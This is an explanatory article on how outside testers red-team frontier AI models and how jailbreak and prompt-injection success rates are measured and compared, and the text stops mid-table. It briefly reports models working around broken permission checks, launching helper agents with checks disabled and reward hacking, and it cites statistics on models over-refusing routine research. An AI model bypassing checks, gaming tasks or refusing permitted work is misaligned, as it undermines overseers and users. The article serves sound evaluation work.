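# Independent red-teaming of frontier AI models: how attack success rates are measured, reported and disputed

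## What outside red-teaming is and what an attack success rate says

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it to find out whether someone with bad intentions could make it do what its developer has tried to prevent. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI, describes the practice as systematic attempts to make a model violate its developer's goal or policy. Developers red-team their own models. In outside red-teaming, the attackers are people the developer does not employ, though it sometimes pays them, and many of them publish how often their attacks succeeded.

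That figure, the attack success rate, is now a common way to rank frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that people traditionally used red-teaming to learn qualitative things, such as which kinds of attack work, and increasingly use it to claim that one system is safer than another. They argue that the published rates often don't support such claims.

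### Basic terms

Suppose a bakery puts a chatbot on its website and instructs it to help customers but never reveal the house recipes. If the owner asks a friend to spend an afternoon trying to get a recipe out of it, the friend is red-teaming the chatbot.

Safeguards are everything meant to stop the forbidden output. They include the chatbot's training to decline such questions and the owner's habit of reading the chat logs and blocking customers who keep trying. Another safeguard is a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests or responses and can block them. The bakery's classifier might read each reply before the customer sees it and hold back any that lists quantities of flour and butter. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, such as a phrasing that gets the chatbot to give the friend the full recipe. If the same trick works for most of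 the recipes, testers call it a universal jailbreak.

In a prompt injection, the attacker instead hides instructions in material that the AI system reads while working for someone else. Suppose the chatbot also summarises customer reviews, and one review contains a line telling any AI that reads it to recommend the café across the street. If the summary then recommends the café, the injection has worked. The problem is much more serious for AI agents, which browse the web and take actions for their users. Some developers call this hidden kind "indirect" prompt injection, and use "direct" prompt injection for cases where a user openly tries to override the developer's instructions.

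### Who the outside testers are

The British and American governments both run institutes that red-team frontier models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two years of attacks on models from most of the leading developers. AISI has since introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which people tried to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models.

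FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit, published a ranking of four developers' safeguards in July 2026. Private firms work for the developers themselves, and a test that a developer orders and pays for is a commissioned test. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh startup, as helping Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stress-test models before release. Trajectory Labs, a smaller firm, has a job notice titled *AI Red Teamer* that seeks people with successful jailbreaks to work on frontier developers' products.

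Companies that sell security products also publish rankings. Cisco lists dozens of models on a public leaderboard, with a separate list for multi-turn attacks, which unfold over a conversation. F5 Labs (2026) ranks models each month by its own security score. In July, scores for the latest flagship models ranged from 93.08 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for xAI's Grok 4.3.

Other red-teamers work without a contract. Unpaid researchers and hobbyists share jailbreaks on forums and social media. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from FAR.AI, drew on these communities and on published papers for the mechanisms behind its attacks. Bounty hunters try to break models for prizes. Kahn reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. These groups overlap, since Gray Swan tests for developers,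 runs contests with developers' money and publishes a free ranking of the same developers' models.

In 2025 the outsiders who examined models most closely did so by invitation and largely before release. The news site CyberScoop reported that between May and August OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, test models stripped of guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes similar access, including completely unprotected versions of its models. The public could already attack models in Gray Swan's contests, which began in September 2024, but readers had little information for comparing developers. FAR.AI wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that developers usually compared a model with their own previous one. During 2026 outsiders began to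 address this with standing public rankings, though invited testing continues. By early December Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* held reports on 78 models.

### The rate and what has to stand behind it

In its simplest form the attack success rate is a fraction:

attack success rate = number of successful attacks ÷ number of attacks tried

The rate also depends on what is counted. Say the baker's friend tries to get 20 recipes, makes ten attempts at each, and succeeds six times, across three of the recipes. Counting attempts gives 6 out of 200, or 3%. Counting recipes gives 3 out of 20, or 15%. Each recipe stands for an attacker goal, meaning one harmful request or action that the attacker tries to get the model to carry out. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the name "attack success rate" misleading because the figure in jailbreaking studies usually gives the share of goals reached,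 not the share of attempts that succeeded. Gray Swan's contests, however, count every message a participant sends as an attempt.

Two attack success rates for the same model can differ widely without either being wrong. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, contains two results on indirect prompt injection. In OpenAI's own automated tests, the model withstood 99.79% of attacks, averaged per query, for an attack success rate of 0.21%. In an evaluation by Gray Swan, the rate was 8.5%, about forty times higher. OpenAI used an automated attacker and averaged over single queries, while Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks from its contests and estimated the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. A rate means very little until the tester has fixed the target, the attacks, the attempt budget, the grader and the set of goals.

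The target is the exact system being attacked. For the jailbreak tests in the same system card, OpenAI attacked the main model without the classifiers and other protections used in the product, and warned that the results measure only one layer of defence. Gray Swan attacked a version with safeguards enabled. Customers use the whole product, so a rate for the bare model probably overstates how easily they could obtain harmful help. That rate is still useful for judging how much protection remains if the outer layers fail.

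An attack success rate also depends on where the attacks came from. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that automated attackers had written to break its earlier models. Those models did worse than Astra, which OpenAI says was to be expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training, which makes Astra's good result more informative, but the comparison is still biased against the earlier models because the prompts were written to break them. This kind of attack is static, meaning that it doesn't change in response to the target, unlike an adaptive attack. In the hijacking contest, CAISI found that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too, but not the reverse. A test that uses attacks developed against a weak model may therefore understate how vulnerable a stronger model is.

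The attempt budget is the number of tries an attacker gets at each goal before the tester records a failure. If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 1% chance of success, 15 tries succeed at least once about 14% of the time, and 392 tries about 98% of the time. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreaking method and 0.31 for an older one. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method had 392 responses per goal from which to pick a success, while the older method had one. The gap may reflect a better method or only more chances, and we can't tell which from the two published rates.

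The grader is the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. Graders make mistakes, and they can make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give a constructed example in which exactly half of all attacks succeed on each of two systems. A grader that is right 80% of the time on each system reports rates of 46% and 60%, because it tends to miss successes on the first and count failed attacks as successes on the second. Testers also have to decide what counts as a success, and *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises them to agree on this before grading starts, since code that helps a defender can look much like code that helps an intruder.

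A badly chosen set of goals can make an attack success rate misleading even when the rest of the test is sound. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, and found that models complied with between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests broke no clear rule. One was about how the subscription model of adult websites works, which hardly any policy forbids, and of the ten on political activities they judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's rules. Much of the apparent weakness was models answering ordinary questions. How hard a model is to jailbreak also depends on the subject of the request. According to Davies, AISI needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for requests about biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests, because developers concentrate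 their defences on a few dangerous subjects. This partly explains why a company can report strong safeguards while users post screenshots of its model misbehaving.

### Whether, how often and at what effort

Outside tests answer three different questions, and much confusion comes from taking an answer to one for an answer to another.

A single success is enough to show that a model can be broken. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red-teaming an "existence proof", and it doesn't require a success rate. Testers have managed to break most models so far. Davies said in 2025 that AISI had jailbroken every model it had tried, and participants in the hijacking contest broke all 13 models at least once. Failure to find a break proves much less. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but Timm and colleagues had left out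 attacks that search repeatedly against a live target and state that the result does not guarantee security.

An attack success rate measures how often attacks succeed, and it can differ widely between models that have all failed at least once. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that contest participants broke 100% of the agents and that one chat in 25 produced a violation. The first figure is no use for choosing between agents. In a contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded, and the rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke anything. Such an average combines the results of a skilled minority with those of a majority who never succeed, so it is a poor guide to what one skilled attacker would achieve.

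Effort can be measured in hours or in money. Davies compared two models released six months apart. AISI broke the earlier one in about ten minutes, with a public attack the team already knew, and needed more than seven hours for the later one. He called time a rough metric, which is fair because it depends on who does the work and what they have tried before. FAR.AI instead estimates what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. Its July figures ran from $58 for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for the two models that withstood the attacks. Effort is arguably the most useful of the three measures for judging safeguards that everyone expects to fail eventually. Seven hours of expert work will put off many casual attackers but not a determined group, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't capture that difference.

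### Tests of safeguards and tests of capability

All of this concerns safeguards, meaning whether an attacker can get harmful help out of a model. A capability test measures how good that help would be. Safeguards get in the way of that measurement, so testers remove them, and a dangerous answer given without them is not evidence of a jailbreak. When the nonprofit SecureBio tested what GPT-6 Astra knows about biology, OpenAI kept its production classifiers off to bring out as much of the model's ability as possible, and also supplied a version with its biology safeguards removed. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute tests models' hacking skills with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled.

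Risk depends on both the model's capabilities and the attack success rate. Jailbreaking a model that knows nothing useful about pathogens does little harm, but even a low attack success rate may be too high for a model that could guide a capable novice. OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections against cyber misuse because the model had reached the highest level of hacking capability in the company's framework.

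Capability results and attack success rates are easy to confuse, especially in cybersecurity, where capability tests also have success rates. The security firm Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. The model was the attacker in those tests, so the figure doesn't measure how easily a person could talk it into helping. Gray Swan's tracker includes a third kind of number in the same list as its attack success rates. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it gives an attack success rate of 1.4% for chemical misuse, which is the chance of a break within one attempt. It also gives 0.8% for "reward hacking", the share of runs in which the model cheated on an ordinary task with nobody attacking it.

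## Choosing the model version, safeguards and settings to test

Identifying a target takes more than a model's name. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers that block offensive hacking and much of biology. Mythos 5 is available to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant blocks lifted. The same request for malware could produce very different results in each, so Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair specifies which version each test used.

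Safeguards also change while the name stays the same. Trajectory Labs found a way to make a variant of Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards like Fable 5's, exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It had developed the approach on an earlier version of those safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Opus 4.8 is an older and less capable model than Fable 5, but the variant served as a stand-in for Fable 5 in most of the outside tests. Anthropic cautions that the stand-in's safeguards are similar but not identical, because one part reads the model's internal activity and has to be built separately for each model.

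Where a tester buys access can also affect which safeguards they test. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company updated its biology classifier on August 6, 2026 in its own apps and developer platform, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. For a while, two testers on different platforms could both have reported an attack success rate for "Fable 5" after attacking different safeguards.

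### The layers of a deployed system

At the lowest layer, the developer gives the tester a model with reduced safeguards. The developer can switch off the classifiers or supply a "helpful-only" version with less training to refuse. Results at this layer show what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards. In a simulated campaign to discourage people from voting, for example, the helpful-only Mythos 5 met 67.1% of the criteria for success. The ordinary version refused essentially from the first turn, so the 67.1% doesn't show what a member of the public could obtain.

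OpenAI (2026) said in an August 4 statement that some outside tests of its models' hacking skills deliberately lower the safeguards and do not show how the models ordinarily behave in public. AISI, for example, had switched off the hacking classifiers that a public user would have faced.

Results without safeguards can still apply to a real product, since Mythos 5's vetted partners use something close to the version Anthropic tested. Such results can also reveal differences between models that safeguards hide. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable at hacking than its predecessor when both ran without safeguards, but about equal when both ran with them.

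The next layer is the developer interface, or API, through which programmers send requests to a model from their own software. Testers like it because they can automate thousands of attacks. Fable 5's classifiers run on the API as well, so testing there is not testing the bare model. The API usually lacks the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation in its app. An attack success rate measured through the API shows what a programmer with an account can get. It may overstate what someone could get from the app, and it doesn't show whether the model or a classifier stopped the failed attacks.

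The top layer is the finished product, with its system prompt, classifiers and account monitoring. Since May 2025, OpenAI has had AISI attack the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in this way, as ongoing work not tied to a single launch. The attack success rate for the finished product comes closest to measuring what the public can obtain, but it doesn't show how strong each layer is.

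Account monitoring is the hardest safeguard to include in a test, because it acts on a customer's behaviour over time. Anthropic points out that real attackers risk detection each time they try again, while the automated attackers in some of its tests got 200 attempts at each scenario. A test without monitoring therefore probably overstates a persistent attacker's chance of success. It is more accurate for an attacker who needs only one answer, since banning the account afterwards doesn't take the answer back.

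### How each setting changes the rate

Anthropic's June card contains prompt injection results with and without an extra set of safeguards. These safeguards are separate from the classifiers for biology and hacking. The figures below are the share of attempts that succeeded. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts.

| Agent's task | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
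|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Mythos 5, thinking | 0.45% | 0.41% |
| Coding | Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Coding | Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.44% | 4.11% |
| Using a computer | Mythos 5, thinking | 0.82% | 0.46% |
| Using a computer | Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Using a computer | Opus 4.8, no thinking | 6.21% | 3.75% |
| Browsing the web | Mythos 5, thinking | 29.7% | 6.5% |
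| Browsing the web | Opus 4.8, thinking | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Browsing the web | Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.8% | 0.0% |

The three tasks used different scenarios, and the browsing attacks came from professional red-teamers, so only rates for the same task are comparable.

Turning safeguards on can change which model looks safest, so a customer who compares models without them could choose the wrong one. In the browsing test without safeguards, Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had the lowest attack success rate at 5.9%, followed by Mythos 5 and then Opus 4.8 with thinking. With the safeguards then in use, Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, Mythos Preview was second at 2.0% and Mythos 5 was last.

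With updated safeguards, Mythos 5 then withstood every attack in all 129 scenarios. This is encouraging, but Anthropic built those safeguards in response to failures on the same test, so new attacks would probably succeed some of the time.

More reasoning doesn't consistently make a model safer. Turning on thinking cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding without safeguards, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browsing. Testing only one reasoning level can make a model look much better or worse, depending on the task.

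**System prompt.** Anthropic sent Fable 5 single harmful requests in seven languages. The model helped with the harm in 3.06% of responses through the API without a system prompt, and in 1.49% with the prompt used on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. The difference was much larger in simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, where Fable 5 handled 58% appropriately without the prompt and 96% with it. Most of these tests used plain requests rather than jailbreaks, but they show how much a product's safety can depend on its system prompt. A company that builds a product on the API has to write its own prompt.

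**Output limit.** A tester can cap the length of a response or the number of steps an agent takes. A low cap makes attacks fail because the model runs out of room to finish, which is unrelated to safety. AISI said that higher limits would probably have improved Mythos 5's performance in its hacking tests. A low cap can also end a run before a classifier flags it. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. A test that stopped after ten turns would probably have recorded fewer blocks.

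An agent that can't open web pages can't follow a prompt injection hidden in one. Even among agents with the same tools, a less capable one may never reach the page with the injection and so look safer than it is. Anthropic accounts for this in its browsing test by counting only the injections that the model viewed.

**Permission mode** determines which actions an agent may take without asking its user. Suppose a hidden instruction tells an agent to email a private file to a stranger. If the agent has to ask first, the user may notice and refuse, but in a mode that lets most actions through, such as Claude Code's auto mode, the email may go out. The tester should state the mode and whether an attack counts as a success when the agent tries to send the file or only when it sends it. Permission checks can also fail to stop an agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos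 5.1 describes rare cases, during the company's own use, in which the model worked around broken permission checks or launched helper agents with the checks disabled.

### The 89% rate for GPT-5

A widely repeated figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 shows the problem with reporting an attack success rate without its test settings. According to VentureBeat, tests by two security firms, SPLX and NeuralTrust, found that GPT-5's "raw" attack success rate was 89% at first and fell below 1% within two weeks of patching. VentureBeat repeated the claim in a later article, but neither article cites a retest that produced the lower figure.

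The first number comes from SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), published on August 8, 2025, too early to include a result from two weeks after a patch. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave GPT-5 an overall score of 11 out of 100 with no system prompt. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) reported this as a failure rate of 89%, which is 100 minus 11. NeuralTrust demonstrated a single jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek, so its work can't supply a rate.

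The 89% failure rate covers more than jailbreaks, because SPLX also tested what it calls business alignment, which includes whether a chatbot promotes a competitor or answers questions outside its job. The result also depended heavily on the system prompt. With a basic one, GPT-5 scored 57, a failure rate of 43%, so a few instructions halved the rate without any patch. With the "hardened" prompt that SPLX sells as a remedy, the overall score was 55, slightly worse than with the basic prompt, although the security score improved.

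Microsoft's red team reached the opposite verdict that same week. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying GPT-5 had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. Both findings could be true, since SPLX's worst result was for a model with no instructions. VentureBeat's comparison table puts the 89% in the same row as a 4.7% rate from a prompt injection test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding, but the two numbers aren't comparable. The fall to below 1% can't be used as evidence of what patching achieves until someone produces the retest.

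### Scoring a request that goes to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the user may still get an answer from another model, which Anthropic calls fallback. At launch, most of Anthropic's interfaces passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic now sends blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5 and still sends blocked offensive hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Its apps switch models automatically, but API customers get a refusal unless they have set up fallback themselves.

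When classifiers pass blocked requests to another model, it is unclear what counts as a successful attack. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to Fable 5. Fable answers 5 harmfully and declines 35. The classifiers block the other 60 and pass them to Opus 4.8, which answers 20 harmfully. The attack success rate is 5% if only Fable's answers count and 25% if Opus's answers count too.

Which rate to use depends on what the tester wants to judge. The 5% rate is correct for judging whether the safeguards keep Fable 5's special abilities away from attackers, because the other answers came from Opus 4.8, which anyone could have asked directly. If the aim is to judge whether the product gives out harmful material, the tester should use 25%. The tester should publish both rates and say which model gave the answers. Reporting 25% as a rate for Fable 5 alone would suggest that its strongest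 protections fail five times as often as they do.

The difference can be large. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get models to complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 57% of tasks against Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards, and on 5% against Fable 5. The attacker could rewind the conversation whenever it was blocked, which suggests that a block counted as a failure and that Opus 4.8 did not answer blocked requests in Fable 5's place. If it had, and Anthropic had counted its answers, the rate for Fable 5 might have been much closer to 57%.

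To score fallback properly, a tester has to know which model wrote each response. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how to check this on Anthropic's API. A classifier block and a refusal by the model itself return the same basic signal, but a separate field usually names the classifier that fired. After one fallback, the API may send later turns straight to Opus 4.8 without marking the switch in the text. The usage record is a reliable check because it lists each model that ran. In the apps, the conversation also stays on Opus until the user switches back. If a multi-turn attack triggers a fallback on its third message, all later messages test Opus.

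A block can also occur partway through a response. The API then keeps what Fable has already written, and Opus 4.8 continues from there. A grader should read the first part separately, since it may already contain the harmful material.

### Refusals by the interface and by the model

The same distinction matters when a tester compares companies. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations, one of which checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreaks. The firm reports API refusals separately from model refusals. If most of a model's refusals come from the API, much of its protection depends on a filter that the company can tighten or loosen without changing the model.

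Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own interfaces, with whatever filters those include. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without classifiers. This fairly represents what a motivated attacker would face, because someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. But a proprietary model's lead in the index may come from its filters rather than from better training.

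The separation also has limits, because an outsider can often see that the API refused but not which part of the system made the decision. The biology software company LatchBio built a benchmark of refusals in biological research, but acknowledges in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that the benchmark couldn't isolate the classifiers' performance from the rest of each company's system.

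### The price of a stricter classifier

A developer can always lower its model's attack success rate by blocking more requests. Refusing every request would bring the rate to zero but make the model useless. Artificial Analysis therefore scores each model on both harmless and harmful requests, then averages the two results, giving more weight to refusing harmful requests.

With Fable 5, Anthropic openly chose to block harmless biology requests along with dangerous ones because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and it advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable models for now. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. That average is reassuring for most customers, but it doesn't show that the blocks fall mainly on people who work in biology and security. Fable 5.1 had fewer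 false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

Strict filters don't necessarily catch dangerous requests. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, models refused between 7% and 74% of routine research tasks, and between 1% and 62% of tasks with a concealed hazard. Many models refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 40% of the routine tasks at the API alone. Because the hazards were concealed, these results show how well the systems detect danger, not how well they resist jailbreaks. They still suggest that some filters react to the subject of a request more than to its risk. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found a similar pattern in 2,390 requests from a student network defense competition. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times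 as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words.

*RefusalBench*, a public ranking of refusals on biology prompts, shows how little a high refusal rate reveals by itself. Nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts. On harmless prompts, their refusal rates ran from 3% for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The ranking combines the two rates in a measure called Youden's J:

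J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

If a score subtracts a model's refusal rate on harmless requests from its refusal rate on harmful ones, a model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a model that refuses nothing. This score makes models easy to rank, but it treats a percentage point of harmful requests answered as exactly as bad as a percentage point of harmless requests refused. A hospital laboratory and a company worried about bioweapons would weigh these errors differently, so a tester should publish both rates and let readers do the weighing.

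The attack success rate and the false-refusal rate should also come from the same configuration. A tester who reports the first with strict classifiers and the second without them describes a combination that no user would get. Anthropic's June card has a sound example. The company gave its coding agent 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate or dual-use ones, and ran each ten times. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.64% of the others. Opus 4.8 refused more of the malicious requests, at 95.24%, but helped with only 94.84% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Mythos 5 on both measures. Choosing between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is harder, because it depends on whether wrongly refusing a security engineer does more harm than helping an attacker.

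## Choosing the attacks and pricing a successful one

After settling on a target, a tester chooses how to attack it. The simplest option is a static set of prompts. A scripted multi-turn attack adds follow-up messages, also written in advance. An adaptive attack changes in response to the model's replies, and a program or another AI model can run it without supervision. Human experts also adapt their attacks, usually with the help of automated tools. The stronger options are usually more expensive and harder for others to repeat.

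Timm and colleagues distinguish adaptive attacks from static ones by whether the attacker uses the model's responses. A follow-up message sent regardless of what the model said is static, even though the conversation has two turns. People often use "multi-turn" and "adaptive" interchangeably, but a multi-turn attack success rate from a script isn't comparable with one from an attacker who uses the replies.

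### Cost, repeatability and strength

Static prompt sets are cheap and easy to repeat, since any tester who has the prompts can send them to newer models. But they become outdated quickly. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because developers patch the ones that circulate widely.

The tests of Fable 5's hacking safeguards show how much a static set of attacks can miss. Anthropic reports that an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on the launch version, using single-turn requests, and the model complied with none of them. AISI's red-teamers attacked the same version and within a few hours had a jailbreak that got it to answer single-turn requests about finding and exploiting security flaws.

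*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of static and adaptive attacks. It ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 goals. Static obfuscation, which disguises a request, almost never worked. The strongest adaptive search got harmful answers from Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of goals and from Fable 5 on 6.1%, counting only successes confirmed by a panel of three AI judges. No human expert took part, and the successes came within the first one or two revisions, so adapting took little effort. The study's conclusion that even the best models "remain reliably breakable" is fair if the attacker will settle for any harmful answer, since the panel confirmed 702 of them from Fable 5. But the strongest search still failed on about 94% of goals with that model, so an attacker who wanted one particular answer probably would not have got it.

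Adaptive search for a universal jailbreak of a well-defended model is expensive. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost over $700,000, far more than most outside testers can spend. The results are also harder to repeat than those from a static set of attacks, because they depend on which model does the attacking, what instructions it has and how long it runs.

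Experts are the strongest attackers, but their results are the hardest to repeat. They rarely work by hand alone. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's red team responded to a refusal by sending thousands of automated prompts from a custom algorithm until the model complied. Results also vary a lot between teams. According to Anthropic, the security firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying established techniques on a ransomware task and failed. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply AISI's published automated technique and found no universal jailbreak, though it did get some single-turn answers. These teams had different tasks from AISI's and mostly attacked the Opus 4.8 stand-in, so their failures don't prove that they were less skilled. Readers need to know who the experts were and what they were trying to get before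 they can interpret a figure such as 20 hours of expert attack.

### Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn results

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) compared two kinds of attack on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model faced 2,006 single-turn prompts and an average of 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt between messages. The results apply to the models themselves, not to finished products with their own system prompts and filters. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, now have successors.

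Eight of the 15 had attack success rates that differed by more than 15 percentage points between the two kinds of attack. The table shows those eight, along with Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
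| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The models' ranking changes greatly between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had almost the same attack success rate on single-turn attacks, about 34%, but on multi-turn attacks Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok the highest. GPT-5.4 did very well on single-turn prompts but came tenth on multi-turn attacks, behind its smaller versions, GPT-5.4 Mini (12.18%) and Nano (12.61%). Anthropic's five models did fairly well on both, with rates of 2.19% to 3.64% on single-turn attacks and 11.16% to 16.20% on multi-turn ones.

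Conley and Chang conclude that a single-turn rate doesn't predict how a model holds up in a conversation. That is a sensible warning for buyers, but the study can't show how much of each gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates is due to the extra turns. Attack success rates against Amazon's three models were 26 to 35 points lower in the multi-turn tests, yet an attacker who can adapt should do at least as well as one who can't, since they could send the same single prompt and stop. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of attacks asked for different things. The weak spots in the single-turn set include profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories include murder, bomb threats and prompt extraction. The tests also counted attacks differently, since the 6,986 multi-turn attacks came from only 1,456 conversations. To isolate the effect of conversation, a tester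 would have to pursue the same goals in single-turn and multi-turn attacks and count the results the same way.

The comparison between the two configurations of Grok 4.1 Fast is cleaner, because the model and the attacks stayed the same. Turning reasoning on cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%. A company that chose the non-reasoning mode for speed would have roughly doubled that rate, probably without knowing it. This result covers only one model, though, and the browsing tests of Opus 4.8 showed that reasoning can also make an attack more likely to succeed.

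Conley and Chang also sorted the multi-turn attacks into five conversational strategies. Averaged over all the models, the strategies' success rates ranged only from 20.04% to 29.89%. Within each strategy, the gap between the weakest and the strongest model was at least 79 percentage points. So in this study, success depended much more on the model than on the strategy. The results by subject are less useful for comparing models, since most are based on five attacks per model. The study also favours prompts that tend to succeed, so none of its rates estimates how often real attackers succeed.

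### How FAR.AI built and screened its attacks

A fixed list of prompts covers only the attacks someone thought to write down. FAR.AI kept the attacks static for its July 2026 leaderboard but assembled them from parts, so it could test far more combinations than anyone would write by hand.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for attacks. Of these, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can work on their own. Another 21 are additions that strengthen a core strategy, 17 change the form of the text or present it in another medium, and 6 are scripted follow-up messages. Each attack uses one core strategy and any number of additions, with at most one change of form and one follow-up. Even these limits allow more than 100 million combinations.

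FAR.AI drew 1,000 of these at random. One experienced red-teamer then composed another 500 from blocks that tend to work in practice. Each pool covers the 23 core strategies about evenly. The red-teamer did not tailor the attacks to any model, so the expert pool is static, like the random one.

FAR.AI tested the attacks on 360 goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half of the goals are technical requests for information that has little legitimate use, and two subject experts reviewed each of these. The other half state their harmful purpose openly and had no expert review. Before using any jailbreak, FAR.AI sent every goal to each model ten times. Fable 5 never complied. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied at least once with one goal, and Grok 4.5 with 15. The models therefore refuse nearly all of these goals without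 a jailbreak, unlike many of the requests that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised.

Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 goals against four models would have taken more than two million queries, so FAR.AI screened the attacks in three stages. The first stage used eight goals per domain and took 240,000 queries. An attack advanced in a domain if it worked on at least four of the eight goals. The second stage used 24 new goals per domain, and an attack again had to work on half of them. The third stage used all 72 goals in the domain. An attack that worked on at least 54 of them (75%) counted as a universal jailbreak for that model in that domain.

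The cheap first stage discards few good attacks. A jailbreak that works 75% of the time has about a 3% chance of failing on at least five of eight goals. An attack that works 25% of the time has an 11% chance of passing, and the second stage would then reject nearly all of those.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-composed attacks |
|---|---|---|
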